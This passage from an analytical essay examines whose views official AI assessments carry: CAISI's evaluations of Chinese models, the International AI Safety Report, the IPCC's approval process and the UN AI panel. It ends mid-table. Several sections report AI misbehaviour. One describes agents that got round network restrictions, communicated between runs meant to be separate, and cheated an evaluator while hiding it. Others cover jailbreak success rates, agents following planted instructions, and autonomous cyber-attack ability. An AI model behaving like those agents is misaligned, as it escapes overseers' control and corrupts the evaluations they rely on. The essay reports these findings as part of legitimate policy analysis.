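The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST within the Department of Commerce. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" centre (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). CAISI's scientists therefore work under a commerce secretary with clear political goals.

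That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, contains both the results and a statement by Lutnick. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In a simulated environment, agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

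Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that the report "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The first claim is a strong but recognisable paraphrase of the benchmark results. The second goes well beyond them. CAISI tested the models of only one foreign company, so its results don't show whether a French or Canadian model is dangerous, and even DeepSeek's shortcomings only "may pose a risk", according to the announcement. Benchmarks also can't establish whether relying on foreign suppliers is shortsighted, which is a question of trade and strategy.

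His statement is good evidence of what his department wants, but it has only political authority. The announcement does not certify the American models as safe or forbid anyone to use the Chinese ones.

The White House's AI action plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, which helps to explain why the evaluation counted "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these as the American models did. The directive meant that CAISI looked harder for some faults than for others, though it didn't settle what CAISI would find.

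### Evaluations without a minister's comment

CAISI's 2026 evaluations are easier to use because they come without political statements. In May, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier but cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In the 2025 announcement, an American model had been the cheaper one. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them to suit the result. The new cost finding is less convenient for Lutnick's argument, and its publication is modest evidence that the testers report what they find.

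CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese model, lists the testers' results and the developer's claims in separate rows. Z.ai had called its model the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI thought this was probably right, but the model scored well below Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 on a private coding test that Z.ai could not have trained on. The assessment does not endorse the model or recommend for or against using it.

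Two official institutes can also give different figures for what sounds like the same gap. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well in cyber skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI put the DeepSeek model's gap at eight months, but across five subjects, so the two findings do not contradict each other. Anyone who writes that "governments have found" a gap of a certain length should specify which government, which models and which skills.

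The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July under both institutes' names, covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. They noted that the simulation had no active defenders and that their overall estimate of the model's cyber ability came from a single benchmark.

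Testers from two governments agreed on a set of results, which is a good reason to take the results seriously, but their agreement is not a joint British and American position on Kimi K3. The assessment does not recommend restricting the model, and it neither approves nor condemns Moonshot's release of the weights. Politicians soon drew their own conclusions. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyber-attacks, and asked what his department planned to do.

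Khanna also cited press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship, and that someone had blocked it from releasing some of its assessments. No disclaimer would reveal either problem. Khanna opposes the administration and was relying on journalists, so his account needs some caution. The published record fits the first claim, since the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation included a count of party narratives and those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not. That does not show who made the decision or why, and the action plan, as Khanna quotes it, required CAISI to publish such evaluations only "as appropriate". If superiors can hold back an institute's reports, the results it does publish may still be sound, but readers should not assume that its tests of a model found nothing wrong just because it published nothing about them.

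## Whose view does the International AI Safety Report express?

The International AI Safety Report expresses the joint judgement of the independent experts who write it, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the project, is responsible for the result. It does not express the view of the UK government, which commissioned it, or of the other governments that nominated advisers. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute help to run the project by doing the administration, but they leave the content to the experts, unlike in the institute's own test reports, where they write up their own findings.

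This is easy to miss because the report has most of the visible features of a government publication and its publicists have called it "backed" by countries.

### From Bletchley Park to a finished text

The mandate dates from 2 November 2023, when the chair of the Bletchley Park summit issued the UK government statement *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). It said the countries present had "agreed to support the development" of an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI, following their commitment in the Bletchley Declaration to build a shared scientific understanding. The statement names 29 countries, including the United States and China, plus the European Union. The report had not yet been written, so their agreement can't count as approval of its contents. The UK government's summary of the summit uses weaker wording, recording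 only that the countries "welcomed the UK's initiative".

GOV.UK accurately labels the chair's statement a "policy paper", because it announced what the UK would do. The UK had commissioned Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, to chair the report, and would set up a secretariat to support him. The statement also barred the report from making policy recommendations.

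The working rules followed in February 2024, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short list of principles and procedures. According to the UK government's page for the 2025 edition, the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed them. Taken together with the account of the process that Bengio and colleagues give in the 2026 edition, the rules produce roughly this sequence:

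1. The Chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
2. The writers draft the chapters, and outside specialists review the early drafts.
3. A consolidated draft goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society.
4. The writers and the Chair consider the comments and use them "where appropriate".
5. The panel sees a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees can ask for a note of the disagreement in the report.
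6. The Chair settles the final wording.

Governments take part directly in this process through the panel. Each participating country nominates one member, as do the EU, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the UK government's July 2025 list of panel members, roughly half of the countries' nominees worked for a ministry or public agency. Some nominees are academics or work in industry. Japan's, for example, was an executive at Sony. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's role as "technical feedback only".

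### Who can overrule whom?

Under the 2024 rules, the Chair has "final decision-making authority" over the report's scope, the choice of writers, and the content, "including wording in the final version". He and the secretariat are supposed to seek consensus among the panel, but he decides if they can't get it.

A panel member whose objection is rejected can have it printed in a footnote or appendix, but can't block or delay publication. The secretariat only advises. But the Chair has no say over who sits on the panel, since each country picks its own nominee and can decline to send one.

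The rules formally covered only the interim and full editions of the first report, and were to be reviewed before any later report. The UK government's notice accompanying them, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), mentions a second publication, and its change log records only a new list of panel members, in July 2025. The same rules therefore probably governed the 2026 edition, though the participants may have agreed changes without publishing them.

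At least one panel member has used the right to object. In the interim report of May 2024, a page headed "Differing views" records the concerns of Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He thought the tone was "excessively negative" and worried that readers would find the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The tables of contents of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no such page. Perhaps no member still objected, or perhaps those who did kept their objections off the record for diplomatic reasons.

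### The marks of government

A reader who didn't know this history would have good reason to think the 2026 edition was a British government document. The copyright line reads "Crown owned". AI Governance Tracker's *DSIT publishes International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.)* gives the edition's number in a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) series as DSIT 2026/001. Of the 14 people named in the secretariat, nine are at the AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio advises. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, wrote forewords.

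Most of these features go back to the first edition, but some details have changed.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | Second report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright line | Crown copyright | Crown owned | Crown owned |
| Series number | DSIT 2024/009 | DSIT 2025/001 | DSIT 2026/001 |
| Ministers' forewords | UK, South Korea | UK, France | UK, India |
| Views of the Chair, contributors and governments | "does not represent" | "does not represent" | "does not necessarily represent" |
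| US nominee on the panel | Yes | Yes | No |

The change in the copyright line is small, but it fits the report's independence. Crown copyright normally covers what ministers and officials write as part of their duties, but the Crown can also own copyright that other people sign over to it. "Crown owned" is therefore the better description of a text by outside experts. The series number shows that the department catalogued the report, not that it agreed with it.

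In the forewords, by contrast, ministers speak for themselves. Each edition had one foreword from the UK and one from the host of the summit at which the report was to appear. Narayan praises the 2026 report's usefulness, calling it "an essential tool for policymakers". Vaishnaw goes further and states as fact something close to a finding of the report, that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "are still immature", with few numerical benchmarks and large gaps in the evidence. He adds his own policy view that fair access to computing power and data is essential.

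Vaishnaw's foreword is the closest thing in the 2026 edition to a government endorsing a finding, but it covers only one finding and commits at most one government. Most of the other countries on the panel have made no such statement.

### Who is left to hold the view?

According to the disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the report should not be assumed to express the views of the Chair, "any particular individual" in the writing or advisory groups, or the supporting governments. Read quickly, this seems to mean that nobody holds the views in the report.

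The disclaimer refers to "any particular individual" and doesn't mention the writing team as a group. More than 30 people wrote the text, and in the first full edition the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". A report can still be a committee's own even if no member would have written it alone and each may dislike a sentence here and there. Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, which makes the team the best candidate for holding the view the report expresses.

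Bengio and colleagues call the International AI Safety Report a synthesis of existing research, so many of its sentences describe what other people have found or where they disagree. A writer can accurately summarise studies of AI-assisted hacking without having a personal opinion on how dangerous it is. But the writers also have to judge which studies to trust and how confident to sound, and they are responsible for those choices.

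After the list of people whose views the report may not represent, the disclaimer states that the Chair "has ultimate responsibility for it". Bengio can be responsible for a statement without agreeing with it, just as a newspaper editor is responsible for a column he thinks is wrong. But his responsibility does give critics one named person to complain to, and he can't blame a government for the wording.

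The disclaimer applies equally to Bengio and the governments, but it is less convincing for him. He could have changed any sentence he thought false, while under the published rules no government could. It is therefore reasonable to assume that he found the whole text at least defensible, but there is no basis for assuming the same of, say, Kenya or Chile.

According to its older disclaimer, the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) "does not represent the views of the Chair", yet it contains a "Chair's note" that plainly does. Bengio, the Chair, added the note about OpenAI's o3 model, whose test results came out after the writers had finished. He wrote that o3 had passed a milestone that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". The first Key Update, a short supplement published in October 2025, kept the same disclaimer. By February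 2026 the disclaimer included the word "necessarily", with no explanation for the change. The new wording is more accurate because it allows for the Chair to share views expressed in the report.

### What does "backed by over 30 countries" mean?

The phrase "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations" can be traced to the second paragraph of a November 2025 press release in which Bengio's office announced the report's second supplement, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025). Further down, the same release used a narrower wording, in which an Expert Advisory Panel of nominees backed the report. For the 2026 edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) kept only the narrower wording.

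The narrower wording is better, though calling a panel that gave technical feedback a backer is still generous. Nobody outside the office can know whether the change was deliberate.

The 2026 edition names 29 countries with nominees on the panel, plus the EU, the OECD and the UN, which makes 32. "Over 30 countries and international organisations" is therefore correct, but a slightly careless writer could shorten it to "over 30 countries", which is wrong.

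"Backed" could mean that a country helped with the work, approved of how the experts did it, or agreed with their findings. There is good evidence that countries helped. They agreed at Bletchley Park to support the report's development, and they nominated people to comment on it. The UK did much more, commissioning the report and providing staff. There is some evidence that countries approved of the process, since the panel agreed the rules. The only evidence that they agreed with the findings is remarks such as Vaishnaw's, and the report carries a disclaimer against assuming that they did.

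According to the July 2025 list, however, the panel "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". Promotion is hard to fit under "technical feedback only", and it would be odd for members to promote findings they thought were wrong. But the task belongs to the members themselves, and a professor in Santiago who gives talks about the report does not commit the Chilean government to its contents.

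### The American refusal

The United States attended the Bletchley Park summit and nominated Saif Khan, a Commerce Department official, to the panel for both the interim report and the 2025 edition. In July 2025 the panel list still included an American, by then a deputy general counsel at the same department. The second Key Update, in November 2025, referred to 30 countries. The 2026 edition, published on 3 February, lists 29, without the United States. The country probably left the panel between late November and early February, unless the November description was already out of date.

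Bengio told TIME that the US had given feedback on earlier versions of the report but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to the magazine's questions, so there is no official American explanation.

A general dislike of international projects could explain the US refusal without any objection to the science, though this is speculation. The Trump administration had been leaving international bodies, and in January 2026 the country left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the White House's AI action plan opposed letting international bodies create frameworks for governing AI.

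That explanation doesn't fit perfectly, though, because the report creates no framework and recommends no policy. The administration also kept working with the British on AI. In July 2026 the US centre CAISI published a joint assessment of a Chinese model with the UK's AI Security Institute, which provides most of the report's secretariat. The US government may equally have disliked something in the text. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, and no one has shown that the US rejected the report's findings.

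It is also unclear what the US declined to sign. The published rules contain no signing step. Panel members comment, the Chair decides, and dissenters may have their views noted. A signature approving the text would make little sense, because the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government, including those that stayed.

"Sign" was most likely shorthand for agreeing to appear in the list of contributors. That would explain why the US is missing from the list, and how a government could comment on the drafts but not be named in the final version. On this reading, the US withheld its name from the project and took no public position on whether the report is correct.

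If that is right, the refusal shows that governments could take their names off the report, so the 29 that remained were presumably content to be named. Their willingness to be associated with a text that some of their own officials had read in draft gives the report a little political authority, perhaps more than the disclaimer suggests. Their reasons may have been quite different, from real enthusiasm to not wanting to offend the British.

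The US also had a milder option, since a nominee who objected to particular passages could ask for a note of dissent, as Seoighe did, and stay on the panel. The US may have wanted no association with the project at all, or it may have thought a printed objection would attract more attention than an absence. Although it left the list, its comments on the drafts may still have left some trace in the final text, since the writers used feedback where they thought it appropriate.

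### Descriptions that go too far

Calling the report "cosigned" by 30 countries gets the number wrong and, more seriously, implies a joint declaration. The confusion may come from the Bletchley Declaration, which was a joint statement by governments. Calling the report "a UK government report" is a more understandable mistake, given the copyright line and series number, but it confuses the body that ordered and catalogued the report with the people who wrote it. The AI Governance Tracker's headline names Bengio and credits the department only with publishing the report.

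Subtler errors concern who chose the experts. The press release for the 2025 edition, the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, referred to "100 world-leading AI experts put forward by 30 countries". Governments and international organisations had nominated only the panel, 33 of the 96 contributors. Most of the others were writers and senior advisers whom the Chair had appointed. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* repeats the mistake for the second edition. The mistake makes the authors sound like national delegates, which is almost the opposite of how Bengio chose them.

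*International AI Safety Report published*, by the law firm Wiggin, calls the report "the work of an international Expert Advisory Panel", but the panel was the only group of contributors whose role was limited to commenting.

Bengio now also co-chairs a separate UN scientific panel on AI, which released its preliminary report in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Some confusion is therefore likely to continue, since "Bengio's international report" could easily mean either report.

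The Australian government's page on the 2026 edition is a better model because it explains exactly how Australia was involved in only a few sentences. It names Australia's representative on the panel, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO, and lists the Australian organisations that contributed. It also states that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, and it does not claim that Australia backed, signed or agreed with anything.

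### How independent are the experts?

The UK government made the strongest claim about the report's independence on its page for the 2025 edition: "There was no industry or government influence over the content."

This can't be literally true. Two sentences later, the same page says that the Chair and writers considered all the feedback they received "and included it where needed". Some of that feedback came from government nominees, many of them officials. If an official points out an error and a writer corrects it, a government has influenced the content, and probably improved it. The claim also comes from the government most involved in the project, so it isn't the ideal source.

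The more modest claim that no government controlled the content is much easier to defend. Bengio wrote in his forewords to both the interim and 2025 editions that it had been important to him that the UK agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists. The published rules give him the final say on the content. His reputation doesn't depend on the British government, and he could have resigned publicly if officials had started rewriting chapters.

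The panel's composition also helps, because a chair who has to listen to 30 governments with different interests may in practice have more freedom than one who answers to a single ministry. China, the United States, the EU and India don't share a view of AI, and an edit that pleased one might well have annoyed another.

Two events suggest, more strongly than any statement of principle, that governments cannot veto the report. In 2024 an official nominee complained that the report was too gloomy, and the Chair published it anyway, with the complaint included at the back. In 2026 the United States declined to endorse the report, and Bengio and his colleagues still published it. The writers may have softened some passages beforehand in the hope of keeping American support, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

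The case against full independence rests more on decisions governments made before the writing began than on changes to the text. The UK chose the Chair, who chose the writers. The summit statement fixed the subject as the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, with a "narrowly defined scope". The rules governments set also require neutrality on policy, which substantially limits what the independent experts can tell policymakers. Even if every expert on the team had concluded that governments should license large training runs, they could not have recommended it in the report.

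It is also harder to tell who chose the report's scope than who chose its wording. The 2026 edition dropped several subjects that the 2025 edition had covered, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, to concentrate on "emerging risks". Bengio wrote in his foreword that the change followed "extensive consultation" and would help the report complement other work, such as the UN panel's. He did not name those consulted, so readers can't tell whether any government asked for the narrower focus.

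The secretariat has more opportunity to influence the report than its title suggests. Under the 2024 rules, it advises the Chair on whom to appoint as writers, collates the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits, and advises on making the report suitable for policymakers. Someone who summarises thirty sets of comments for a busy Chair can affect which ones he notices, even without meaning to. Most of the named staff work for the UK government, and the five people from Mila only partly balance this. The UK has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international home for it. The rules don't require anyone to publish the panel's comments or the writers' replies, so outsiders can't check how much the secretariat influences the report.

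These arrangements give governments, especially the UK, influence over the questions the report addresses and some opportunity to influence the answers, but they don't let any government dictate an answer. A sceptical reader should therefore pay more attention to what the report leaves out than to whether officials altered what is in it. A statement that a risk has grown is the writers' own claim, and its credibility depends on their evidence. The report was commissioned on the condition that it offer no opinion on what to do about such a risk, so its silence isn't evidence that the experts think nothing needs doing.

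## What changes when governments approve a scientific report themselves?

Governments that approve a scientific report find it harder to disown later, but the scientists lose some control over the wording. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for its member governments, a few determined delegations can keep a sentence out of the summary that most people read, whereas no government can block a sentence in the International AI Safety Report. The IPCC summary has more political authority than any expert report on AI risk, but it takes longer to produce and can be vague or silent on questions that divide governments.

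### How the IPCC approves a report

Scientists write IPCC reports, but governments take part from the start. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), member governments agree on a report's scope and outline, and they and observer organisations propose authors. An elected bureau then selects the authors. Outside experts review the first draft, and governments and experts review the second. Government delegates then meet to endorse the report, and the level of endorsement differs for each part.

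| IPCC term | Part of the report | What governments agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Summary for Policymakers | Every line |
| Adoption | The longer text of a Synthesis Report | Each section |
| Acceptance | The full underlying chapters | That the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced |

"Adoption" here is only a form of endorsement, and it does not turn a finding into anyone's policy.

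Delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers with the scientists who drafted it. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), the scientists' presence ensures that any changes are "scientifically robust" and consistent with the chapters. The scientists can therefore resist errors, but they can't make governments accept an accurate sentence, and deleting a disputed sentence is often the easiest way to end the dispute.

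Governments review the chapters less closely than the summary. The cover must state that the working group accepted the report but that it was "not approved in detail", and the lead authors are responsible for the content. After acceptance, the authors can make substantive changes only to keep the chapters consistent with the summary. Governments' edits to the summary can therefore lead to changes in the chapters, but only to a limited extent, because the summary must also match the chapters and the authors must list the changes in writing.

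### What governments removed in 2014

The best-documented dispute concerns Working Group III, which covers ways of limiting emissions. Its delegates met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve a summary. The draft showed emissions by country income group, which made clear that much of the recent growth came from upper-middle-income countries such as China.

The 1992 climate convention divides countries differently, into listed developed countries, which have heavier duties, and all others. Governments were due to reach a new climate agreement in Paris the following year, and some developing countries feared that an approved text with income groups would become a basis for new obligations. The delegates could not agree, so the material was removed.

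Writing in *Science* that July, several of the report's authors drew different lessons from the episode. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, in *Getting serious about categorizing countries*, regretted the loss of information that policymakers could have used. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, in *Political implications of data presentation*, thought it too simple to blame politicians for interfering with science, because how data are presented has political consequences. For instance, a chart of current emissions by income draws attention to fast-growing economies, while a chart of all emissions since 1850 would draw attention to rich ones. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx defended the governments' role in *Mapmakers and navigators, facts and values*.

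Anyone who read only the summary lost a useful account of which kinds of country were driving the growth in emissions, although the figures remained in the underlying report. In return, governments with sharply opposed interests all approved the rest of the summary, including the finding that emissions had grown by 2.2% a year from 2000 to 2010, up from 1.3% a year over the previous three decades.

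Delegates cut the summary's text on international cooperation even more heavily. Robert Stavins, who helped to lead the chapter on that subject, wrote in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* that they had removed almost three quarters of it. The worst losses concerned comparisons of countries and agreements between them, probably because the same governments were about to negotiate these subjects.

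Similar disputes begin well before the final session. According to *governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, some governments have opposed references to "fossil fuel" in report outlines, partly because oil producers wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change. Another chapter, *politics of approval*, traces governments' attempts to shape the text back to the election of the bureau. It adds that governments often receive the final draft of the summary only a day, or even an hour, before the approval session opens.

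### What approval buys, and what it costs

The terms usually used to describe this trade-off come from *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a study by David Cash and colleagues of how scientific advice comes to influence decisions. They argued that advice needs credibility (adequate evidence and arguments), salience (relevance to what decision-makers need) and legitimacy (the perception that the people who produced it were unbiased and treated opposing interests fairly). They found that efforts to increase one of these normally weaken the others somewhat.

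Letting every government speak made the process behind the Berlin summary more legitimate, but the deletions made the summary less salient for anyone designing a climate agreement. Legitimacy in this sense differs from political authority, because a government can think that scientists treated it fairly and still reject their findings. Line-by-line approval is unusual because it offers evidence that governments both had a fair hearing and accepted the words.

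Approval also takes time. The IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a full cycle of reports, although much of that time is due to the volume of the science. In 2025 its members could not agree on a timetable for the current cycle. Many wanted the main reports ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted governments to have more time to review the reports before approving them, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Such a delay would be worse in AI because a finding about the best models can be out of date within months.

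In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Hadrien Pouget and colleagues doubted that one body could be broad, politically inclusive, scientifically independent and fast at the same time. They therefore suggested dividing the work between a UN process, which would cover many subjects and include every country, and a narrower assessment of the risks of advanced AI, which independent scientists could produce more quickly.

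### Does approval make denial harder?

Defenders of the IPCC's system reply that government approval is worth the lost time and sentences because it makes a report harder for governments to dismiss than one from an independent panel. A minister can dismiss a report by outside experts as their opinion, but it is more embarrassing to dismiss a sentence that the minister's own delegation agreed to, especially when the other governments remember it doing so. The IPCC describes endorsement by governments as "underpinning the report's authority".

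The argument is sound but has limits, as events in 2018 showed. In October, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C. At the UN climate talks that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it. The State Department explained that welcoming the report would mean endorsing it, and that the United States had not endorsed its findings.

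So a government took part in line-by-line approval and two months later denied having endorsed the result. That makes little sense under the IPCC's definitions, in which approval is the strongest form of endorsement. But the four governments argued over a verb and didn't dispute the summary's text, which suggests that approval had made an open attack on the science less attractive.

### A UN panel whose text no state approves

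The UN's scientific panel on AI does not use the IPCC's approval system. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), asks for one annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", plus thematic briefs when the panel sees a need. These are to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain.

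The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. An open call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them. Governments could nominate people, but no country has a seat of its own. At most two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.

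States voted on the panel's members but never on its findings. The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations record. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. The panel had not yet met, so the states that voted in favour could not have been approving anything it wrote.

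The resolution includes no step for states to approve the panel's reports, and the panel's FAQ states that its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year, and the panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records a session on 19 June where delegates could hear about the panel's work, twelve days before its first report came out.

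Governments have some leverage over the panel's future. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference at a review due in 2027, and the panel relies partly on voluntary contributions. A government that disliked a report could try to close the panel or cut its funding, which is a cruder form of influence than editing a sentence.

### The July report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report, "Preliminary Report", on 1 July. The report carries United Nations copyright and a disclaimer that it "does not represent the views of the United Nations" or the official position of any government. The disclaimer is clearer than most about whose views the report does represent. The panel's members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings" ("unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous"), and no member has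 to endorse every point.

The panel first met on 3 March and produced the report 17 weeks later. The IPCC procedures call for at least six weeks of expert review, then two rounds of government review of at least eight weeks each, unless the members decide otherwise. Review alone would normally have taken at least 22 weeks. The comparison slightly favours the UN panel, because an IPCC assessment is far longer and the panel called its report preliminary.

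The panel also compared countries by name, reporting that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%. It warned that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". Given what happened to the income groups in Berlin, American or Chinese delegates might well want those sentences removed.

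On the risk of losing control, the panel wrote that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems "are lacking". It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and it found growing evidence that some already do not. It wrote that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence.

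UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the report's message "clear" and urged leaders to act on the evidence "without delay", according to Xinhua. He was entitled to praise the report, but he was not speaking for the member states, which have not approved it.

### The September brief

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows how quickly a body can work when it needs nobody's approval. It concerns an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's web summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes what the agents did during cybersecurity training and tests between May and July 2026. With no human directing the individual steps, they got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and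 cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

The brief appeared on 21 September, about two months after the events. The panel drew on the companies' disclosures and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It concluded that stopping the agents this time does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control might be or how soon one might happen. It reviewed safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any.

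Publishing quickly had drawbacks here too. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is also more dramatic than the web summary and includes the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Governments approving the text line by line would probably have removed that sentence, which in this case might have improved the text.

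### The American position

The United States has opposed the panel but has not boycotted everything around it. It let the founding resolution pass without a vote in 2025. In February 2026, nine days after the International AI Safety Report appeared without an American nominee, it voted against the panel's members. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that it was "strongly objecting" to the panel. Yet in July a White House science adviser spoke at the Geneva dialogue where the panel presented its report. Tanner and colleagues recount that she emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

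Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel despite the US vote against it. They serve as individuals, so their names on the report are no evidence of US support. For the same reason, that vote is poor evidence that the US government disputes anything in the report.

### Objections to the panel's framing and openness

Some critics think the panel's wording shields AI companies. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had defined AI by its "human-defined objectives". Salvaggio traces how later definitions stopped mentioning the people who build the systems.

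Salvaggio's criticism has some merit for the definition but less for the report, because the panel also wrote that many decisions about training data and safeguards "sit inside private firms". Government approval may not have helped, since by Salvaggio's own account the OECD dropped the words "human-defined" in its 2023 revision, three years before the panel wrote its report.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make a similar complaint about the September brief. They argue that OpenAI's agents did what the company had set them up to do, since it gave them a fixed goal and weak constraints. In their view, the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They wanted more emphasis on legal liability.

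The panel acknowledged this. The brief, as quoted by Tucker and colleagues, attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", and the press release calls neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson". But the release also calls the agents' misaligned goals the "more insidious and grave concern", so the critics are right about the emphasis.

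They also ask why the panel chose this case. In August, Tanner and colleagues wrote that the forthcoming briefs would cover the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work, but the first one to appear was about something else. The most likely explanation is that a serious incident had just happened, and the resolution lets the panel pick its own subjects. Still, outsiders can't see how it decided.

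This is part of what Tucker and colleagues call the panel's "structural opacity". The IPCC is more open, publishing its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is final. The UN resolution requires nothing similar of the panel. The panel could publish all of this without giving any government a veto, so its independence does not depend on this lack of openness.

Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleges close ties between the panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The General Assembly's resolution requires candidates and members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. A public register of interests would be more useful than government approval, which would be a poor remedy because delegates can judge a sentence without knowing who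 funded its author.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is a different kind of text, because governments wrote it and agreed to it in their own names. It therefore carries no disclaimer. The governments declared that the most significant capabilities of frontier models carry "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI making disinformation worse.

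The price of that agreement is vagueness, which is easiest to see on a single subject.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Content on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
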